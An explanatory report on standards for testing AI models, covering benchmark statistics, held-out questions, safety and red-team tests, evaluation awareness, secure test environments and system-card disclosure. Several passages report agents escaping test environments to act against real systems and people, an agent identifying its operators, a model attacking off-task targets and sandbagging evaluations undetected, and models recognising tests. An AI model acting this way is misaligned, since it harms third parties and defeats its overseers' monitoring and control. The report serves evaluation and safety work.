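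More attempts would still not show how well a model attacks networks in general, because they all use the same simulated network and so cannot measure *B*, the variation between tasks. AISI has only two such networks, so it does not use them to calculate time horizons. Its time horizons come from a larger set of shorter tasks, but only six of those would take an expert eight hours or more. The simulated networks also lack active defenders, and models can set off alarms without penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI's conclusion is a good example of the qualified claim that NIST's draft asks for.

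### What commenters wanted to change

NIST did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, but some commenters published their own, including researchers at Princeton University. They liked the three-stage structure but thought NIST paid too little attention to reliability. They had tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks.

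NIST's draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Researchers at Princeton University want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and used five per task. The made-up benchmark shows why this could matter. The average score is 74%, but it rises to 80% if one success in ten runs is enough and falls to about 53% if the model has to succeed all ten times. The higher score is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying, and the lower one when a company wants to process refunds without supervision.

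Money spent on extra runs can't be spent on new questions, and the earlier table suggests that new questions are a better use of it for estimating general ability. But measuring consistency requires repeating some questions. A standard could tie the number of runs to the claim, so that a tester who says a model is reliable would have to run each task several times.

The Princeton researchers also asked NIST to have testers reword prompts, introduce faults such as failed connections, and ask models how confident they are. Testers should report how serious the failures are, because an average gives the same weight to a badly formatted answer and a deleted database. On a customer service benchmark, the researchers used another AI model to check transcripts for broken rules. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which accuracy scores could not have shown. The researchers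 also found faults in the benchmark's answer key, which made agents that had confidently given a correct answer look overconfident until the faulty tasks were removed.

In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), eighteen civil rights and civil society groups objected that a well-run test can still measure the wrong thing. The letter describes a trial of the draft guidance on models that recommend houses to buyers. The groups want tests of AI for housing, lending, employment and similar fields to check for two kinds of discrimination: treating people differently when they are identical except for a protected characteristic such as race, and applying a rule that looks neutral but leads to worse outcomes for a protected group.

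Much of this goes beyond a capability test, and NIST could not make it mandatory in a voluntary guideline. But NFHA also ran into problems that any tester could have. Its staff read the raw data and found invented answers and broken prompts that the automatic scorer had missed. They also worried that they couldn't repeat the test if the company behind their grading model withdrew it. A standard should require testers to plan for losing a grading model, for example by keeping human-graded answers to check a replacement against.

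The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks for guidance on tests that support certification. The organisation says that insurers and regulators increasingly use evaluation results, and that many of the people reading them are not technical. An engineer may know not to read much into a three-point gap between two models, but an insurer might set different prices because of it.

### Public or held-out questions

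Models may learn the answers to published test questions in training, but outsiders cannot check the quality of questions that are kept secret. NIST chose secrecy for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which it launched on 27 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Outside organisations supply unpublished datasets, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. In its road map, NIST (2026) promises to publish each model's score with a measure of uncertainty and hopes to expand the program to hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields.

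AITE has begun with three specialised tests. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons), 10,000 on images of genetic variants and 3,000 on recognising public safety events in pictures. It includes only one model, named "Example Model 1". NIST warns in its *FAQs* that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones. For now, AITE is therefore more useful as a trial of the method than as evidence about frontier models.

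The strongest evidence for requiring held-out questions comes from public benchmarks whose answers have leaked, such as SWE-bench Verified. Developers can also train for a public test without having seen its answers. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). Armadin sells security testing, so it benefits if public tests look inadequate.

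Some material also should not be published because it is private or dangerous. Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI, worked with NIST's centre on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Max Fenkell, Scale's policy chief, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that people could trust the results only if the questions were new to the models.

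Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI testing centre and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, supports the government's classified benchmark for cyber skills but wants a public tier of tests beside it (Taylor, 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). In his plan, anyone could use the public results to see which tasks a system handles dependably, which ones it gets wrong and what nobody has tested yet. He would start with biodefence, child safety and the labelling of synthetic media. Federal agencies could then ask suppliers for results from these tests before buying a system.

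A clear advantage of public questions is that outsiders can find mistakes in them. OpenAI and independent critics could audit SWE-bench Pro because its tasks were open. If 30% of a secret benchmark's tasks were faulty, only its owner could notice, and the owner might not want to check.

Taylor expects critics to object that a published test shows an adversary what to evade. He replies that the algorithms protecting federal computer systems are public, and that people trust them because NIST developed its recent standards in the open. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an exam gets easier once everyone knows the questions, while a good cipher stays secure even if its design is public. Cryptographers also keep the key secret, so the closest equivalent for AI would be a public testing method with secret questions.

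A standard could require testers to publish the definition of the ability, the harness, the scoring code, some sample questions and the results. Testers would keep the questions in current use private, let independent reviewers inspect them in confidence, and publish them after retiring them from the test. They would also have to control how the questions reach the model. A developer usually runs a closed model on its own servers, so it could see and keep the questions unless it gives the testers a copy of the model or agrees not to store the questions.

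Testers could look for leaks by randomly dividing a pool of questions into a public set and a held-out set, then comparing a model's scores on the two. A much higher score on the public set would suggest that the model had seen those questions or trained for them. This works only with enough questions. With 100 in each set and the same variation as in the made-up benchmark, a gap of up to about 11 points could easily be luck. With 400 in each set, that figure falls to about 5 points.

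## What should a standard for safety tests require?

When a model completes a difficult task in a capability test, the testers know it can do the task. Many safety tests have to support the opposite kind of claim, for example that a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, or that nobody can get past its safeguards. A single success disproves such a claim, but a failure has several possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have written a poor prompt, set the spending limit too low or given up too soon.

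Testers have little settled science to help them. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes the measurement of AI safety as "still relatively immature". In 2024, UK AISI published a template for part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The template is for showing that a model does not have offensive cyber capabilities. Testers need an argument as well as data, because the data alone can only show that the model did not display these capabilities in the tests that were run.

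### How much a clean result shows

Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of doing something harmful in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, which is the highest true rate that a clean result leaves reasonably open:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs, all without harm | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
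|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A model that fails all ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack could still have a success rate of about 26%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. If it fails every attempt in a larger number of runs, *n*, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so testers need about ten times as many runs to lower it by a factor of ten. Even a 0.1% failure rate may be too high for some harms. A service that handles a million requests a day would produce 1,000 failures a day at that rate.

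The calculation also applies only to runs like the ones in the test. Attackers look for unusual inputs, and they may use more computing on each attempt than the testers did. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising an agent's computing limit changed its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it could solve. Sixty unsuccessful attempts under a low limit are therefore weak evidence about what would happen under a high one. Testers who report no failures should give the upper bound and the computing limit in the same sentence.

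### From a threat to a conclusion

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), developers base their tests of dangerous capabilities on threat modelling. They identify, analyse and try to quantify possible threats, usually with help from experts in the field. The tests cover abilities that could increase risks to public safety, such as helping to develop chemical or biological weapons, carrying out advanced cyberattacks or acting autonomously in certain ways.

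A standard should make testers write down which obstacle to causing harm each task represents and which obstacles they did not test. For example, a threat model for a biological weapon might start with a person who has no laboratory training and lacks written knowledge, practical skill, equipment and materials. A model could supply some of these more easily than others. Testers can measure written knowledge with a set of questions and practical skill with a supervised laboratory exercise on harmless material. Neither test would show whether the person could buy the materials, so a reader who isn't told this could mistake a good quiz score for the ability to carry out the whole plan.

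A standard should also require elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the intention to test without underestimating a model's full capabilities as a common feature of developers' policies. Outside testers can do this only with the right access. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), UK AISI asked developers for a "helpful only" version of the model alongside the version for release. It also wanted to switch safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) and talk regularly with the company's technical staff. Without this access, testers may record a refusal as an inability, even though a criminal who steals the model or gets around its safeguards would not face the same refusals.

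Testers then need something to compare the result with. If a model answers 40% of a set of virology questions correctly, that could be better than most experts or worse than a student with a search engine. The right comparison depends on the threat. To find out whether a model could replace a scarce specialist, testers should compare it with specialists. Measuring how much it adds to what a novice can already do requires a human uplift study, which compares novices who use the model with novices who have only the internet.

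A standard should require testers to draw conclusions only about what they tested. If novices with a model did no better than novices without it, testers can report that result, but they should not conclude that the model is safe, because they did not test other users or other routes to harm. Whether the result should stop a release depends on a threshold, which the testers may have had no part in setting.

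### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind shows how much work such a comparison takes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and safety training, but no instructions for the experiments.

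The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use the internet but not AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means the models could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting even a large effect. If the true rate without models were 6.6%, researchers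 would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

Some of the other results favoured the AI group. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger and significant. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, though the trial doesn't establish it.

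Leading models already outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, which makes the small effect more surprising. In the chat records, the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in the molecular cloning task they often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which may partly explain the result. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. A benchmark of well-written questions cannot measure whether a beginner knows what to ask or can carry out the instructions by hand.

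The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. It doesn't show what later models would do, or what any model would do for trained scientists, teams or people with more time. The sessions ended in August 2025 and the paper came out in February 2026, so waiting for such a trial before each release would delay a developer by many months. Developers could not reasonably use the 2025 result to clear a model that is much better at biology, or treat the result as evidence of danger.

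A more practical requirement would be to repeat the trial at intervals and run the cheaper benchmarks on the same models. Testers could then learn which benchmark scores tend to go with real gains in the laboratory. They would also have a reason to order a new trial early if a model scored far higher on the benchmarks than the models in the last trial.

### Everyday hazards

Harm to ordinary users is easier to test, because testers can send a chatbot thousands of prompts and read the replies. MLCommons, a nonprofit, has made the most developed attempt at a shared test. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which covers twelve hazards, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, privacy, defamation, and bad advice on health, money, law or elections.

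The MLCommons process starts with a written assessment standard that defines each hazard, describes the kinds of user the prompts should represent, and explains which replies count as violations. MLCommons then collects prompts designed to draw out such replies. Developers can practice on one set, but MLCommons keeps another hidden for the test, for the same reason that testers hold back questions in a capability benchmark.

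Several AI models, each fine-tuned for the job, grade the replies together. People rate a small percentage of the replies to check the models' accuracy. This check is especially important for chatbots that rarely give harmful replies. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, and that the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. The measured violation rate would be 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the flagged replies would be harmless. Testers should therefore publish the grader's error rates for each hazard, not only its overall accuracy.

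MLCommons uses the results to grade a system overall and on each hazard, on a five-level scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". The separate grades are useful because a tutoring company and a bank would worry about different hazards. The method includes a reference system for comparison, so a grade partly reflects how a chatbot performs relative to others. A buyer still has to decide whether a grade is good enough for a particular use, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

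Version 1.0 tests only one prompt and one reply at a time, in American English text. Testing single exchanges is a serious limit for hazards such as self-harm, where danger may build up over a long conversation. Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may respond well at first, then give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context. A refusal rate also doesn't count safe and useful answers as successes, so a developer could improve it by making the model refuse more often.

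MLCommons calls AILuminate an industry standard, but it is not a formal ISO/IEC standard. Its working group was open to anyone and made design decisions by consensus, much as a formal standards body does. Contributors included employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia, which have an interest in how their products score. Ghosh and colleagues name standards bodies among the benchmark's intended users. ISO and IEC could most easily adopt the hazard definitions and the rules for hidden prompts and grader checks. The published standard would have to omit the prompts themselves.

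### Safeguards and the people who attack them

Safeguards are technical measures meant to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. In February 2025, UK AISI proposed principles for evaluating them, with a template to help developers apply the principles. The usual test is red teaming, in which people or automated programs attack the safeguards. If a red team reports only that it found no way past them, readers can't tell whether two generalists tried for an afternoon or twenty specialists tried for six weeks.

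A standard can make those two cases easy to tell apart. It can set a minimum number of hours or attempts, and require some testers to have broken similar systems before and others to know the dangerous subject well enough to judge whether an answer is correct. It can also specify what the team sees, such as the design of the filters or the reasons for blocked requests, since a team with inside knowledge may find weaknesses that an outsider would need months to discover. The report should give the time and cost of the first successful attack, because these are a better guide to a determined attacker's chances than a pass or fail.

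An average success rate can mislead. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. That is about 3.4% of the attempts, yet every model was vulnerable. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts and a 97% chance within 100. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each failure and can reuse whatever works.

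No standard can control how inventive a red team is or anticipate attacks that nobody has invented. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates "universal jailbreaks" against the best-defended systems. These attacks work across many harmful requests. A safeguard that passed a careful test in January could have failed in March without any change to the model. Red-teaming results should therefore have an expiry date, and a new type of attack should trigger a new test.

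Models with openly available weights need a different kind of red team, because anyone can modify them. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on safeguarding open protein models by removing hazardous material from their training data. It found that the method works but may not last once someone fine-tunes the model. Testing only the original version would have missed this weakness.

Access can also depend on decisions that neither the tester nor the developer controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using some of the most advanced models. By 12 October 2026, UK AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A standard can list the access a good test requires, but testers may still have to report that they did not get it.

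### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods rely on a model behaving in the test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that somebody is evaluating it. A model that recognises a safety test might follow the rules more carefully than usual, or perform worse than it can on a dangerous task. The result would then not show how the model behaves in use.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that signs of a model's awareness of being tested increased during one experimental OpenAI training run. The researchers looked for these signs in the model's written reasoning, so they could have missed cases in which the model suspected a test but didn't write that down. One run is not enough to establish how common such a rise is, but it shows that a test can lose some of its value during training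 even if nobody changes the test.

Comparisons between models are harder. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models recognise tests and how easy each test is to recognise, using transcripts from ordinary use and from the safety tests that developers currently report. It identifies two sources of bias in earlier work. The choice of model that produced the ordinary transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the measurements and could change the ranking of models. Prompts that detected test awareness well in one model could also do little better than guessing in another, so a low score may reflect the wrong prompt. A standard would have to specify both the prompt and the model that produces the ordinary transcripts before anyone could compare developers.

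Clues that an AI agent is being tested can also come from its computing environment. In April 2026, UK AISI placed an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified UK AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can do this could work out that its task is a test.

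Testers could report results separately for runs in which the model's reasoning mentions being tested. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 4 of 100 runs. If it mentions being tested in 80 runs and follows the rules in all of them, then it broke the rules in 4 of the other 20. The overall rate is 4%, but the rate among runs that don't mention it is 20%. The two groups of runs may differ in other ways, so testers should also run the same task with and without obvious clues that it is a test.

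OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests and set levels at which this would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Such a limit could backfire if developers met it by training models not to mention tests, because the models might still recognise them. OpenAI also advises against letting automated graders see a model's reasoning during training, because the model could learn to hide reasoning that monitors need to see. A standard that limits evaluation awareness should include this rule too.

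### A secure place to run the tests

A safety test can cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. In 2026, models being tested at several organisations reached real systems outside the test, in some cases because the test environment was misconfigured. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, UK AISI reported that agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber evaluations.

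*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that UK AISI gave its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used that access against real systems. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October, it was able to resume most of its evaluations.

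On 16 October, three other agencies published more detailed advice. NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. They do not count an action as uninstructed if an outsider tricked the agent into it. They use a separate term for near misses.

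These definitions would let testing organisations count incidents in the same way. The practices also contain several requirements that an auditor could check:

- Give agents only the permissions they need, and route any network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved destinations.
- Assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.
- Keep the monitoring systems and logs out of the agents' reach, and test whether the monitors can be fooled.
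- Stop an affected run automatically, pause similar agents and preserve the evidence.
- Before restarting, verify that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Testers can tell an agent to stay inside the test, but the test may exist to find out whether the agent follows instructions. They may also have switched off the safeguards to see the model's full abilities. The guidance recommends rehearsing emergency shutdowns and using short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke.

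Stricter containment can make a test less accurate. An agent without internet access may score lower than an attacker's agent would, and an obviously artificial network may make the test easier to recognise. Testers can reduce both problems with realistic simulations. In September, UK AISI used simulations to study whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside its task, without putting any real organisation at risk, and found that it did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. If a simulation leaves out tools that an attacker would have, the report should list them so that readers know whether the score is likely to be too high or too low.

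### Testing during development

Tests shortly before release come too late for incidents that happen while a developer is still training or testing a model. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) argues that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. The institute calls for new technical practices and controls at that stage. It hopes to establish best practice with developers first, rather than impose requirements on them, and this could later inform formal standards. The institute has three years of testing experience, but its approach depends on developers' willingness to take part.

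Testing during development means examining checkpoints, the intermediate versions of a model saved during training. METR found that developers' safety policies include timelines for testing, such as during training and before and after deployment. Tests on fixed dates could miss a sudden improvement. Developers could instead run a short, inexpensive set of tests on frequent checkpoints, then run the full evaluation when those scores jump or after a set amount of additional computing.

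The American agencies want a structured risk assessment before a training run or evaluation begins, and they want leaders to approve the start only if they find the risk acceptable. One assessment can cover several runs. Developers usually assess a model after training it, but before a training run they would have to judge one that does not exist yet, using tests of the previous model, forecasts of the new one and evidence that the environment can contain a model more capable than expected.

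According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. OpenAI considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This is a demanding test, although the strongest existing models may be weaker than the one in training. The description is OpenAI's own, so a standard would need to require records that let someone else confirm it.

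A model may learn from incidents that happen during training. If an agent earns a reward for a run in which it broke out of its environment, training could make the behaviour more likely. If the developer penalises the exact signs that the monitors caught, the model may learn to avoid those signs and keep the behaviour. The American agencies therefore ask for "training-safe recovery", which avoids reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect later. To check this, developers could keep some monitors entirely separate from training and use them to compare checkpoints from before and after the incident.

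## What should developers disclose about their tests?

Developers run many safety tests themselves, so outsiders depend on what developers publish, either by choice or because a law requires it. The main source is usually the system card (some developers call it a model card), which a developer releases with a new model to describe its tests and their results.

A correct score can still mislead readers. In April 2025, OpenAI's system card for its o3 model reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. Readers could easily conclude that o3 was no better at this than o1. But OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify all the correct answers.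 On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version. OpenAI's card named the format, but few readers would have known that it could hide a difference between the models.

### The STREAM criteria

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposes a standard for what system cards should contain. Its eight authors include researchers from METR, SecureBio, Stanford University and GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM is a proposal by researchers, not a formal standard, and its first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities.

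It has 28 criteria in six groups. Each criterion has a minimum level and a list of further details needed for full credit. The table gives one example from each group.

| Group | Number of criteria | Example of the minimum | What full credit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Name the ability that the test measures and the threat it relates to, including the type of attacker | Explain why the test is a good measure of that ability and where it falls short |
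| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Give the number of questions the model answered | If the original test is longer, give its length and explain how testers chose the questions |
| Elicitation | 3 | List the prompting methods, tools and harness | Give the limits on time or tokens, the settings and, if possible, sample prompts |
| Model performance | 3 | Give a confidence interval or similar measure with the score | Give the number of runs |
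| Baseline performance | 5 | Give the number and qualifications of the people who took the test for comparison | Explain how testers recruited them and any likely bias |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | State which results would have changed the conclusion | State whether the developer registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible outsider |

Another criterion covers what can be concluded from a score. McCaslin and colleagues give the made-up example of an easy multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates average 60%. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score is only weak evidence of that skill, because real laboratory work is harder than the test. For full credit, the developer has to publish such cut-offs, justify them and state whether it chose them before or after running the test.

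A card earns one point on a criterion if it includes the minimum and all or most of the further details, half a point if it includes only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. Graders score each benchmark separately, except on the last group of criteria, which they can apply once to the whole card. Some criteria are alternatives, such as the three that apply when people grade the answers and the three that apply when an AI model does, so at most 23 criteria apply to a benchmark graded in only one of these ways. McCaslin and colleagues consider a card sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. They award half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

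Developers get credit only for information in the card itself. If a benchmark's original paper includes expert scores, the developer has to repeat them in the card. This is a little more work for the developer, but otherwise every reader would have to find the paper and check whether the developer had changed the test.

STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could describe a badly designed benchmark completely and receive full marks, though readers would have what they need to find the faults. The first version also leaves out human uplift studies and red teaming. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in the model cards it examined. A perfect STREAM score could therefore cover less than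 half of a developer's evidence.

### How three system cards scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti all helped write STREAM. They used it to score the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three cards date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so the developers couldn't have followed it. Two of the researchers graded most of the benchmarks independently, and then all three discussed the disagreements. They sent the results to the companies for comment.

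The criterion on uncertainty shows how the cards differed. For VCT, Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave none.

OpenAI and Anthropic, however, disclosed more about human baselines than Google DeepMind did. They gave experts' scores on VCT, while Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of the six benchmarks and possibly matched them on the other three. The comparison on VCT favours the model, because the experts had taken the harder version of the test.

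OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Combined, the best examples of each criterion from the three developers' cards at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met eight. Each company could therefore improve its reporting considerably by copying what its competitors already publish.

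No card even partly met the other seven criteria. For instance, none included a sample question. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested memory for facts or the ability to plan. One example with the dangerous details removed would have made this much clearer.

The developers also did not explain which combination of results would have led them to a different conclusion. Anthropic gave a threshold for each benchmark, but did not say how many the model would have to cross before the company raised its risk level. In another made-up example, from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer lists five warning signs and sends them to the British and American testing institutes before the tests begin. Any three would raise the risk level. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may want to weigh the evidence as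 a whole, so they suggest publishing an indicative list that a developer can later depart from. Even a non-binding list would make it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result.

The three companies were among the most open at the time, so these scores probably overstate how well the industry reported its tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven developers and listed no chemical or biological tests for DeepSeek's R1. Reed and colleagues also acknowledge that their grading involved judgement and that others could reasonably disagree with some of their marks. Theirs appears to be the only published scoring of developers' cards against STREAM, and much has changed since spring 2025.

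### Reading a card from September 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to give harmful help. The prompts cover biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. STREAM's first version does not cover this kind of test, but several of its criteria still help readers interpret the results.

One criterion is that developers disclose which safeguards were active. OpenAI states that it attacked the model directly, without the classifiers and other protections it uses in its products. The results therefore describe only one layer of defence, and an attacker using the product would face more. OpenAI also gives 95% confidence intervals, which meets the minimum requirement for reporting uncertainty.

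The way OpenAI built the test affects the comparison between models. OpenAI used other AI models to write the prompts and instructed them to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra refused more often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI notes in the card that some of that gap is expected because the prompts were aimed at Astra's predecessors. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attacks. Readers could not learn either of these facts from the refusal rates alone.

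STREAM also asks developers to report uncertainties that could have changed their conclusions. OpenAI reports that, when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. This makes a low score on a dangerous task less reassuring, though it does not show that Astra underperforms deliberately on its own.

Developers sometimes correct their cards after release. On 22 September, OpenAI changed Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had misconfigured the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, gave the limit for one test as one million tokens. Six days later, Anthropic corrected the card to state that the test had no limit. Any estimate of what an attacker would have to spend would have been wrong if it relied on the original figure. Both companies list such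 corrections in a dated change log. STREAM has no criterion for this, but a standard should require developers to keep a log and keep earlier versions available, since people may have relied on them.

### Reports that software can read

STREAM comes with a three-page template that developers fill in with ordinary sentences. A machine-readable format would store much of the same information as labelled fields in a data file. For OpenAI's VCT result, the fields could include the version of the test, the answer format ("one correct answer"), the number of questions, the active safeguards, the token limit, the score and its confidence interval.

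Software could then warn a reader who tried to compare o3's 59% with a score from the harder version. It could also search a hundred cards in seconds for missing confidence intervals. NIST's zero draft on documentation, which lists fields for models and datasets, could be a starting point. But a program can check only whether a developer has filled in a field. A biology expert would still have to judge the explanation of why a test is relevant to a threat, so a standard needs both the data file and the prose.

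Developers should also disclose the conditions under which testers worked. McCaslin and colleagues describe a separate proposal called Audit Cards, which covers matters such as the testers' resources and any independent review. STREAM itself calls for developers to report how long the safety team had to consider the results before release. A team given two days may miss problems that it would find in two weeks.

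### Information that could help an attacker

The main objection to full disclosure is that it could help someone cause harm. An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information, such as a missing step in making a pathogen. An attention hazard arises when publicity leads people to a dangerous idea they might not have considered. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could create both.

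Secrecy also makes it easier for companies to hide inconvenient safety data, as some have done before. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured evidence about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while the drug exposed patients to heart risks.

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a compromise in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which sorts information by who may see it.

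| Tier | Who may see it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | The research question, general methods, main findings, limitations and a harmless sample question |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, elicitation techniques |
| 3 | Those responsible for managing the risk, such as the developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

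The tiers agree with STREAM on many points, including the sample question. The clearest conflict is over elicitation. Under STREAM, developers should publish their methods in detail unless the details are sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum places those details in the second tier, though it notes that many experts wanted them public. It suggests publishing something more general, such as the number of hours testers spent.

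Hours spent testing are a poor substitute, because a team can spend 500 hours on bad prompts. It would be better to sort the details by how useful they are to an attacker. Token limits, the number of attempts and the list of tools help readers judge a test and would probably help an attacker very little. The exact prompt that got past a safeguard is much more dangerous to disclose. The Forum's tiers also protect proprietary material, so a standard should require developers to state whether they withheld something for safety or commercial reasons.

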